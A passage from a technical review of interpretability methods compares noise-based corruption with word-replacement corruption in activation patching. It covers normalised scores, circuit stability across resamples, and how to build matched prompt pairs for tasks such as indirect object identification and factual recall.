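In some conditions, the noise barely changed E, so the denominator was close to zero. These cases were worst in the marketing scenario, where they produced extreme scores. The measure itself may contribute, because an estimate can move from 50 to 59 without changing its first digit. Pradhan and Goley winsorised the scores, replacing every score below the 5th percentile with the value at the 5th percentile and every score above the 95th with the value at the 95th. Each curve is based on 224 conditions, so this changes about 11 scores at each end.

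Winsorising keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating an average, but it doesn't correct ratios that a small denominator has inflated only moderately. Their finding that valid and impossible statistics give nearly identical curves is fairly safe, since both curves were treated the same way. They also conclude that the presentation loses its influence when other sources agree with the analyst. Noise on the presentation is likely to change the estimate least under those conditions, so the raw total effects would be more informative there than any ratio.

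An alternative is to divide the average indirect effect by the average total effect. For example, suppose two prompts have total effects of 0.40 and 0.02 and indirect effects of 0.20 and 0.03. Their individual scores are 0.5 and 1.5, and the average of 1.0 suggests complete repair. Dividing the averages instead gives 0.115/0.21 = 0.55, because this method gives little weight to the prompt that was barely damaged. The 47% calculated from Meng and colleagues' averages is also a ratio of averages.

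Word swaps cause the same problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied it in a score called faithfulness, which is a circuit's change in the measure between corrupted and clean input, divided by the full model's change. They call the score's distance from 1 unfaithfulness. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, where the model must prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". For one prompt in this task, a circuit of 31 connections in GPT-2 small had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, and a larger circuit reached about 80.

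The extreme unfaithfulness values came from dividing by a small number rather than from added connections damaging the circuit. Wu and colleagues found that these values occurred mostly on prompts where the full model's own change, which is the denominator, was close to zero. On those prompts, the gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller than on other prompts. They also found a subtler contributing factor. When the total change is small, importance is spread more evenly over the connections, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of it.

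### How many random draws are enough

Noise adds a source of variation that word replacement doesn't have, because the experimenter can corrupt the same prompt again and get a different result. How much this matters depends on whether the claim concerns an average or a single prompt. If effects vary between prompts with standard deviation s(p), and between draws on the same prompt with standard deviation s(d), then the standard error of an average over P prompts with n draws each is

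√[s(p)²/P + s(d)²/(P × n)]

Suppose the standard deviations across prompts and across noise draws are both 0.2. With 128 prompts and one draw each, the standard error is 0.025. Using ten draws per prompt reduces it only to 0.019, while using ten times as many prompts with one draw each reduces it to 0.008. For the map of a single prompt, the error is 0.2 with one draw and 0.06 with ten. Lu and colleagues' single draw per fact was therefore adequate for their averages, but would be a poor basis for a claim about an individual fact, such as the one about Virginia State Route 33.

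It also helps to use the same noise in the corrupted run and the patched run. If each run's result has a standard deviation of 0.05 across draws and the two results have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.022. With separate draws it would be 0.071, and variation unrelated to the patch would hide the indirect effect.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Variation in scores is easier to see when researchers use the scores to choose a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the data, the method or the corruption changes. They argue that researchers should report the uncertainty of a component's effect, as for any other estimate.

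They began with exact patching on the IOI and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. For every connection and every prompt, they put the connection's corrupted value into a clean run and recorded the change in the measure. They then calculated each connection's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores across prompts divided by the absolute value of their mean. This was often around 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with edge attribution patching, the fast approximation.

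A score with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 has a standard error of only 5% of its mean when averaged over 100 prompts. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences in how much a connection matters from prompt to prompt. But researchers then keep only the connections that score above a cut-off, so a small shift in the average can move a borderline connection into or out of the circuit.

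Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped 100 datasets for each task, drawing prompts at random from the original set with repeats allowed. They extracted a circuit from each dataset with EAP-IG, the variant of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. For every pair of circuits, they computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size that share two thirds of their connections have an index of 0.5. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

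| Task | Model | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
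| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The overall mean is 0.56, or 0.50 without the perfect score for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuit for that task is a single connection, so the perfect score means little.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are harder to identify reliably in larger models. However, the right-hand column shows that the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of IOI prompts and on three quarters or more of subject-verb agreement prompts. These circuits don't reproduce the behaviour they are supposed to explain, so their instability may reflect poor circuits as much as an unstable mechanism. The greater-than results are better evidence for the conclusion, because those circuits were right about 79% of the time and still overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42.

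Freshly generated datasets gave a higher mean index of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. The increase is odd if sampling alone causes the variation, since fresh prompts should differ from one another at least as much as resampled ones. Bootstrap samples may give a lower index because each leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and so contains less information. But the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI also fell, from 0.66 to 0.15, which suggests that the datasets differed in more than how the prompts were drawn.

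Méloux and colleagues also varied the value that replaces a connection's clean value. In corrupted patching, the replacement comes from the matching corrupted prompt, and in mean patching it is an average over the dataset. They list each circuit's overlap with a reference circuit. In the cases below, the reference is identical to one of the two circuits being compared, so the other circuit's listed overlap is also the overlap between the two.

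| Model and task | Connections, corrupted patching | Connections, mean patching | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb agreement | 26 | 26 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 16 | 28 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject-verb agreement | 25 | 24 | 0.96 |

The lowest index, 0.57 for sets of 16 and 28 connections, is possible only if all 16 are among the 28 (16/28 = 0.57). In the other two rows below 1, the larger set also contains the whole smaller set. The disagreement between the two kinds of patching was therefore almost entirely about how many connections to keep.

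Other choices made a bigger difference. When Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small on IOI but interpolated between activations instead of inputs, they found five connections, only one of which was among the usual 20. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on greater-than, taking the median score across prompts instead of the sum gave a circuit of 10 connections, only 3 of which were in the 28-connection reference circuit.

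In the experiment closest to causal tracing, Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 and extracted circuits at each. Both the circuit error and the overlap between circuits changed with the amplitude, so the circuits depend on noise strength. The coefficient of variation of the overlap peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. The overlap was most uneven across pairs of circuits at that amplitude, but the circuits were not necessarily least alike there.

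The amplitude of 0.2 is also hard to compare with the usual three standard deviations, because its unit isn't stated. If it is a multiple of σ, the peak is at a fifth of one standard deviation, far below the levels used for tracing. If it is an absolute standard deviation, it would be between four and six standard deviations of GPT-2 XL's embeddings, based on the noise values reported for that model, though GPT-2 small's embeddings have their own scale.

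Finally, Méloux and colleagues varied many choices at once for greater-than in GPT-2 small and compared 330 circuits. The circuits were unstable, but they differed only within a small part of the model. Of its 32,491 connections, 464 (about 1.4%) appeared in at least one circuit and 94 in at least 30% of them. Only four appeared in more than 80%, according to the paper's list of frequencies, though the caption of the accompanying plot gives seven. They point out that the Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core with a changing periphery.

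### How much of the instability comes from the method

Wu and colleagues responded in June 2026 that part of this variation comes from the estimator and part from mixing differently worded prompts. Their argument about the estimator starts with the EAP-IG formula. Imagine moving from the corrupted to the clean input in K equal steps. Let a(j) be an activation after j steps and g(j) the gradient of the measure with respect to that activation at the same point. Then

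EAP-IG score = [a(K) − a(0)] × average of g(0), …, g(K−1)

This gives every gradient the same weight, even though the activation may hardly move in one step and jump in the next. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by the movement that takes place in its own step:

CEAP score = sum over j of g(j) × [a(j+1) − a(j)]

Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first step and rises to 10 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 0.1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 10 × 0.55 = 5.5. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 0 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1. The gradient of 1 shouldn't count, because the activation didn't change in that step. Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches add up to the output, the exact form of their score always ranks the branches in the same order as true patching, while the EAP-IG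 score can get the order wrong.

They tested both methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. For each task, they took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, treating each sentence template separately. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and matched the full model about equally well. This supports the claim that the estimator causes some of the instability. Because the sampling procedures differ, these tests can't show how much of Méloux and colleagues' result would disappear with CEAP. A better approximation also couldn't remove the spread they found with exact patching.

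Wu and colleagues studied the effect of wording by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none across groups. In one case, they patched a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt into another prompt, and the model then favoured singular verbs. They also found template-dependent circuits on IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. An average over mixed templates therefore describes a blend of circuits, and each resample can change the proportions.

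This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues' finding that paraphrased datasets gave *more* similar circuits than resampled ones. The two results could both hold if the paraphrased datasets contained similar mixtures of templates, but neither shows whether they did. Wu and colleagues also suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can be worded in endless ways. Their per-prompt comparisons cover two small models and a few simple tasks, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The advice to analyse templates separately is better supported. It also applies to noise experiments, since an average over CounterFact mixes statements about locations, languages and professions with different sentence structures.

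### What a report of a noise experiment must state

An experimenter should report the noise factor, the value and source of σ, and the absolute standard deviation of the noise. Méloux and colleagues give noise amplitudes without a unit, which makes their result hard to use. An experimenter should also report the number of noise draws per prompt and whether the corrupted and patched runs share the same draws.

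Readers also need the total effect in its original units, because a normalised score of 0.5 could mean half of 18 percentage points or half of 1 percentage point. An experimenter who drops prompts with small total effects, or clips their scores, should also report the rule and the number of prompts it affected.

The spread between draws on the same prompt should be reported separately from the spread between prompts, because more draws reduce only the first. For experiments that produce a circuit, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling the circuit stable. The index should be reported with the circuits' sizes and errors, or a difference in size will look like a disagreement about content. Méloux and colleagues also advise varying the noise amplitude. For a causal trace, repeating the experiment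 at k = 2 and k = 5 would triple the computation and show whether the peak stays at the same layer.

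## Replacing words to make a contrasting prompt

Token replacement corrupts an input by swapping chosen words for others of the same token length. Unlike adding noise, this usually changes the prompt's correct answer. If the new text is also a normal prompt for the task, the replacement is *symmetric*, and either prompt could serve as the clean input. The experimenter's choice of words determines which difference between the two runs the patches will trace.

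### Requirements for a matched pair

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the general rule that the corrupted input should remove the relevant information and keep everything else as similar as possible. For example, the prompts "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" differ only in the city.

The prompts must have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. If the tokenizer splits "Paris" in two but keeps "Rome" whole, the fourth token is "capital" in one prompt and "the" in the other, and a patch at that position mixes up two parts of the sentence. To prevent this in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) checked that every first name in their data is a single token in all the models they tested.

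There must also be a known wrong answer, here "France". The logit of "Italy" minus that of "France" should then be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one. This works only if the model completes both prompts correctly and immediately, but it might instead continue both with "the". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) avoids this problem in pairs built from CounterFact by adding the same instruction to both prompts, which is to answer only with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". The model then also has to choose from a list, so patching may find components that wouldn't be needed to complete the sentence without the instruction.

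The two prompts should differ in only one property, which is the hardest condition to meet. Swapping Rome for Paris changes the country, but also everything else the model associates with the two cities. Grammar can force further changes. Wu and colleagues used the pair "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The senator likes to watch television shows and". The verb has to change along with the noun, so the model could get the grammatical number from either word.

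Another of their subject-verb agreement pairs was "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". Only the second noun changes, and the pair contrasts something different from the senators pair. These two pairs produced the reversed verb preference described earlier. On "The teachers the parent", the probability difference was 0.120 for the full model and 0.072 for the circuit found on that prompt, but −0.224 for the circuit found on the senators prompt.

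### Names and years

In indirect object identification, the simplest method replaces the second occurrence of the repeated name with a third name. In a sentence that introduces Amy and Laura and ends with "Laura decided to give it to", the second "Laura" becomes "Nicholas", so nothing marks either Amy or Laura as the recipient. An experimenter can also replace all the names with three unrelated ones, as Wang and colleagues did to compute average activations. Another option is to repeat "Amy" instead of "Laura", which changes the answer from Amy to Laura.

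Changing 1732 to 1701 in Hanna and colleagues' greater-than prompts keeps the century and the rest of the sentence the same, but makes the endings 02 to 32 right instead of wrong.

How much damage this does depends on the original start year. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the model spreads its probability evenly over the 98 endings from 02 to 99 when given "1701". For an original start year of 1732, 67 of these endings are valid and 31 are not, so the measure is (67 − 31)/98 = 0.37. For 1790 it is (9 − 89)/98 = −0.82, and for 1702 it is (97 − 1)/98 = 0.98, which means hardly any damage. Prompts with early start years would therefore contribute little to the average total effect.

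### What each replacement traces

Heimersheim and Nanda list several replacements for the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and the property each one traces. The correct answers in the middle column follow from the names.

| Names in order | Right answer | Property traced |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (clean) | Mary | |
| John, Alice, John | Alice | where the model represents the names |
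| Alice, Mary, Alice | Mary | where the model represents the names |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | name and position of the indirect object |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | none | features specific to the task, such as the repetition of a name |
| Alice, Mary, John | none | features specific to the task, such as the repetition of a name |
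| Alice, Bob, Charlie | none | all relevant components |

A component that signals only "the answer is the second name" has the same output for "John, Mary, John" and "Mary, John, Mary", so patching between these prompts does not detect it. Patching with "John, Mary, Mary" does, because the answer there is the first name. Only the replacements in the last three rows detect a component that signals only that some name occurs twice.

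The original table describes "Mary, John, Mary" as changing the positions of the names without changing which is the subject and which is the indirect object, but Mary has become the subject. The replacement that fits this description is "Mary, John, John", where the answer is still Mary but her name now comes first. The stated property does fit the printed example, so the error is probably in the description.

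Mueller and colleagues include the "Mary, John, John" pattern among the eight altered versions they supply for each sentence. It can't serve as a corrupted input in the usual sense, because the right answer doesn't change and there is nothing to restore. But it allows a more precise test. If an activation carries only the position of the indirect object, copying it from "Mary, John, John" into the clean run should make later components select the clean prompt's first name. The model should then answer "John", which is wrong for both prompts.

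The choice of replacement also sets the scale of the scores. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on this task. If it does equally well with the roles reversed, "John, Mary, Mary" changes the difference to −3.56, so the total effect is 7.12. With "John, Mary, Alice", nothing in the prompt favours either name, so the difference should be near zero and the total effect about 3.56. A patch that raises the logit difference by 1 then has a normalised score of 0.14 with the first replacement and 0.28 with the second.

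The prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden have the same limitation as "Mary, John, Mary", since the correct answer to both is a country. An experimenter could expose the components that select a country as the kind of answer by keeping Merkel and replacing "leader" with "daughter", so that the correct answer becomes a person's name. However, that pair would hide components that identify Merkel.

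Heimersheim and Nanda make a related suggestion for an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing both words shows which components matter. Replacing only "Nobel" in some prompts and only "Peace" in others helps show which component depends on which word.

### Relabelled answers in multiple-choice questions

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. For multiple-choice exams, they corrupt the prompt by replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leaving the four options unchanged. They argue that patching then traces how the model connects the question to the options, because only the clean prompt pairs the options with a specific question.

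They contrast this with MIB, which they say corrupts such prompts by changing the option labels, for example from A, B, C, D to 1, 2, 3, 4. They argue that the resulting circuit consists mainly of connections that match labels. The model can reason about the question and recall the relevant fact the same way in both runs, so patching doesn't detect those steps.

Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted input "defines the task to a large extent". For that reason, their benchmark fixes the altered versions of each prompt in advance, so that every method is tested on the same comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that was built on this benchmark and kept the fixed inputs.

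They alter only the format of school science questions because the questions vary too much to share a token-by-token template. For simpler questions about the colours of objects, which do share a template, they also supply versions with a different noun or colour.

The objection is strongest for pure relabelling. The benchmark also includes versions that change the order of the options, for example by moving "pink" from D to C. Components that locate the right option behave differently in the two runs, so patching can find them. Patching still misses the recall of a fact, such as that a tiger gets its stripes from its parents. Wu and Barez base their argument on the design of the prompts. A direct test would extract a circuit with each kind of corruption and check which circuit the model needs to recall facts.

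Removing the question, as Wu and Barez do, has a different weakness, because a model may still favour the right option. They give three marketing questions as examples, scored by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the others. In one example, removing the question lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score from 0.96 to 0.53, so the model still strongly favoured the right option. Wu and Barez mention a bias towards certain option positions as a possible cause. In another example, removing the question raised the score from 0.17 to 0.39.

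Their score for a circuit can hide this problem:

score = 1 − min(|M(clean) − M(circuit)| ÷ |M(clean) − M(corrupted)|, 1)

The absolute values keep the score between 0 and 1 but discard the direction of the change. A circuit of 250,000 connections scored 0.68 on the question where the corruption had helped the model. The generic question also usually differs in length from the original, so the two prompts don't align token by token unless the experimenter pads them.

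### Four ways to corrupt the same information

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, compare corruption methods in models that process proteins instead of text. These models take a protein as a sequence of amino acids, one token each, and fill in masked positions. The sequences in the study contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences, and one amino acid in one copy is masked. The model can find the answer by looking at the other copy, so that is the copy the researchers corrupted. They tried four methods:

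- replacing amino acids with their likeliest evolutionary substitutes, which have similar chemical properties
- replacing amino acids with their least likely substitutes
- shuffling the segment
- masking it

All four methods preserve length and alignment. A control applied the same damage to a segment at the same distance on the other side of the masked copy. Damaging the repeated segment reduced accuracy much more than damaging the control segment, which confirms that the model relies on the repeat. Corrupting 20% of the repeated segment had a weaker effect, but replacing half of it with the least likely substitutes had nearly the same effect as replacing all of it.

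For each method, Pomerants and colleagues extracted the smallest circuit from the model ESM-3 that retained 85% of its performance. The likeliest substitutes gave the smallest circuits, especially when the two copies were not identical. They compared circuits by recall, the share of one circuit's components that another circuit also contains. Most of the components in the circuits from the likeliest substitutes also appeared in the circuits from the other methods. These circuits also performed comparably when evaluated with a different corruption from the one used to find them.

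Results for individual neurons were similar. Shuffling recovered 83% of the neurons found with the most likely substitutes. Among those that respond to biological categories, it recovered 73.5%. A biologically chosen corruption seems most likely to bias the results for these neurons. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. The mildest replacement produced small circuits, which also fits the construction rule, since a substitute with similar chemistry changes little besides the exact match.

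Some of the overlap is unsurprising, because the circuits include most of the model's MLP layers. More importantly, the result has limited application to text because all four methods remove the same information, the match between the two copies. Comparing them is like comparing Alice with Nicholas as the third name in an IOI sentence. It is little help in choosing between breaking the repetition and reversing the roles, which remove different information.

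Studies of text models provide similar evidence for substitutions within one kind of prompt. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

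To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. Their main result supports the view that circuits with different connections can do the same job. However, they varied the tokens in the task but not how they corrupted it.

Circuits often fail to transfer when the prompts change more. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They tested 136 pairs of variants in three models, counting a failure only when the loss in performance exceeded an estimate of the noise. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Because these variants also changed the clean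 prompts, the failures can't be attributed to the corruption alone. But they suggest that the protein result shouldn't be extended to corrupted prompts with a different structure.

### Generating and checking pairs

When prompts follow a template, a program can produce matched pairs in bulk. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 IOI sentences with their altered versions by filling templates with names, places and objects. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, did the same for logic problems, in which a model works from given facts and rules to a conclusion over several written steps. Their program makes four kinds of corrupted prompt:

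| Altered part | Choice that changes |
|---|---|
| A fact used in the solution | which premise the model selects |
| The conditions of two rules | whether the model adds another premise |
| The condition of a rule used in the solution | which rule the model selects |
| The search method in the worked examples | which premise the model selects |

Some of these changes require others to keep the prompt consistent. When the program alters a fact, it must also alter the list of known facts that the model has written so far. When it switches the worked examples from one search method to another, it must find a solution of the same length.

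Nguyen and colleagues then patched clean activations into the corrupted runs. Patching at the altered words located attention heads that read the information, and patching just before the model's choice located heads that use it. They also disabled these heads to test whether they mattered on problems outside the generated pairs. Performance fell sharply on two established logic benchmarks but only slightly on a test of general knowledge.

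A generated prompt can meet every formal requirement and still be harder for the model than the original. Mueller and colleagues report accuracy on each altered version, and some of the drops are large. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all the colour questions correctly with the labels A to D, but only 52% when random letters replaced them. On the easier set of science questions, the same change lowered its accuracy from 73% to 26%. In such cases the model often fails the task on the altered prompt, so the corrupted run doesn't show it doing the same task with a different answer.

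Replacing one word can also make a true statement in the prompt false. The colour questions state the fact they ask about, as in "Salmon meat is pink". When only the noun was replaced, giving "A banana is pink", Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 70%. When both words were replaced, giving "A banana is yellow", its accuracy was 96%. The drop probably occurred because a pink banana conflicts with what the model has learned about bananas. However, the test set had only 50 questions, and the other two models capable of the task showed little or no drop.

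The usual remedy is to filter the pairs. Pomerants and colleagues kept only sequences that the model handled well and for which the corruption changed its prediction. This filter removes pairs with almost no effect to explain, but it also excludes cases in which the model finds the answer in another way. For example, corrupting the repeat did less damage in natural proteins than in artificial sequences, probably because the surrounding sequence offers other clues.

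If no matched prompt exists, the experimenter has to relax one of the requirements. Changing only the format, as in the science questions, keeps the alignment but loses the contrast in content, while a generic question keeps the contrast but loses the alignment. For sums with several numbers, Wu and Barez used an unrelated sum with equally many numbers and a different answer, which changes every number at once. If there is no clear wrong answer, the experimenter can measure only the logit of the right answer. Replacing activations with averages, or with values from unrelated text, requires no matched prompt but gives the experimenter less control over what differs.

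### Narrow and broad contrasts

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model, because they help show what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter then patches all the components outside the circuit and checks that the model still performs the task. A narrow contrast would make this check too easy, because the model could pass even if the circuit left out components that behave the same way on both prompts.

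Even a narrow replacement can change more than one property of an arithmetic prompt. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", Mueller and colleagues give a broad replacement with two random numbers, 42 and 29, and they use this kind of replacement in most of their experiments. They also give narrow replacements that change a single digit, such as 24 and 64. But 7 + 4 requires carrying a 1 and 4 + 4 doesn't, so a patch between these prompts could identify components that represent the digit or components that handle the carry. Replacing the original numbers with 28 and 65 would change the ones digits and keep the carry. Comparing the results from the two corrupted prompts could help to separate these effects.

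Broad sets of prompts isolate mechanisms less precisely, and a circuit that combines two mechanisms can still score well. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task of recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the circuit for boxes had 0.12 on addition, so the tasks depend on different connections. Yet a single circuit extracted from the mixture reached 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. This circuit combined the two mechanisms, and only 28% of its connections were in both separate circuits.

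### Causes that a comparison misses

Even with a well-matched pair of prompts, patching can miss components that contribute to the answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither caused it to break.

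The same can happen when two neurons feed a third that is already near its maximum output. Replacing either one's activation alone changes almost nothing, so a search that patches one component at a time misses both. In an example from Mueller, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both raise the score of country names. If the two kinds of terms always occur together in a narrow set of prompts, patching can't separate the neurons' contributions. More varied prompts could make this possible, which is another reason to use several contrasts.

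A related case is a backup component that acts only when the main one fails, like the backup name movers in IOI. Patching finds the main component, but it finds the backup only if the experimenter disables the main one first.

Mueller also argues that causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have survived without it. Likewise, a component can affect an intermediate step but have little effect on the final answer.

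To illustrate this, Mueller returned to a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small Pythia model. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in it explained where that feature came from. Mueller used the same method but measured this feature's activation instead of the difference between two answers. The new circuit included features that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

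It is uncertain how often patching misses redundant causes. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy of the rock-throwing kind in a large language model. Components with similar roles often add to one another's effects, so each still has a measurable effect of its own. But Mueller argues that missing even a few components could matter, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions. Later work by Makou and colleagues lends this some support, since they attribute the differences between their circuits partly to redundant routes, any one of which the search can drop.

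Mueller recommends more varied data, patching in both directions, and interventions on several components at once, but doesn't propose abandoning counterfactual comparisons. MIB, which Mueller led the following year, still relies on corrupted prompts. For IOI circuits, it uses only one kind, in which a third name replaces the repeated one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can directly measure whether a circuit is complete only in a model they trained to contain a known circuit.

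## Noise and word replacement compared on the same tasks

Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare Gaussian noising and token replacement. On five tasks, they corrupted the same tokens in the same prompts with each method, then copied clean activations into the corrupted runs. The noise's standard deviation was always three times that of the token embeddings, and the replacements usually produced another normal prompt for the task. The two methods gave different maps of patching effects on every task, but neither method's maps were consistently sharper, and how much they differed often depended on the measure used.

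### Factual recall

Replacement needs matched prompts, so Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs from the facts that Meng and colleagues had collected. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt served once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL had an average logit difference of 6.85 and gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%, compared with 27.0% on Meng and colleagues' 1,000 prompts.

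In the noise runs, they added noise to every subject token and used the answer to the other prompt in the pair as the wrong answer. They then restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token, moving this window through the model.

Under noise, the effect peaked around layer 16, close to the peak in Meng and colleagues' traces. Under replacement, the peak was hardly visible by either probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high as under replacement, and GPT-2 large showed the same contrast. (The first three layers also had large effects, but the first MLP layer strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task.)

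Some of the difference in height comes from the scale. Because every prompt is used as both the clean and the corrupted input, replacement turns the average logit difference into −6.85, while noise may only bring it near zero. As with reversed roles on IOI, this doubles the total effect and halves the normalised score of the same patch. Probability has a similar bias. Adding 3 to a logit difference of −6.85 raises it to −3.85, which leaves the right answer with at most 2% of the probability, while adding 3 to a difference of zero gives the right answer 95% of the probability that the two answers share.

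But a change of scale shrinks the whole logit-difference curve equally, so a peak at half the height would still stand out from the layers around it. Under word replacement, the peak hardly stands out. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to matter more for repairing a noised subject than for distinguishing Honus Wagner from Don Shula. This may be because noise also hides what the two have in common, such as their connection with American sport, and the middle layers restore it.

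Meng and colleagues also hypothesized that the retrieval happens at the last token of the subject. To test this, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at each position and summed the effects over all layers. The table gives the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
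| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

By both measures, the last subject token stands out more under replacement than under noise. Replacement therefore strengthens the evidence for that token, although it weakens the evidence for the middle layers. The choice of measure matters just as much. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total than the last subject token, which no longer stands out at all.

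### Arithmetic

For the arithmetic task, Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two solved problems and a third to complete. They used numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication, because the tokenizer splits large numbers. They drew 200 prompts, discarded those the model got wrong, and either noised the two numbers in the last problem or replaced them with random ones. Then they restored one MLP layer at a time at the prompt's last position.

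For addition and subtraction, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. Noise therefore doesn't always exaggerate peaks. The difference in scale can't explain the reversal from factual recall, since it should lower the scores under replacement here too. The two experiments differ in the model, the position and the number of layers restored at once, and it is unclear which of these causes the reversal.

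The original study of this task, by Stolfo and colleagues, used replacement and reported a very pronounced peak. Zhang and Nanda reproduced it and found that much of it comes from the measure, which is

½ × {[P(r, patched) − P(r, corrupted)] ÷ P(r, corrupted) + [P(w, corrupted) − P(w, patched)] ÷ P(w, patched)}

where r is the right answer and w the wrong one. The first fraction usually dominates, because replacement leaves the right answer with a tiny probability and the formula divides by it. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 10.1% gives a first fraction of 100, while a rise from 10% to 20% gives 1. Noise usually leaves the right answer with more probability, so the same formula gives much less extreme values.

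### Indirect object identification

In 500 IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the subject. They either added noise to it or replaced it with the indirect object's name, which turns "John, Mary, John" into "John, Mary, Mary". They restored the output of one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

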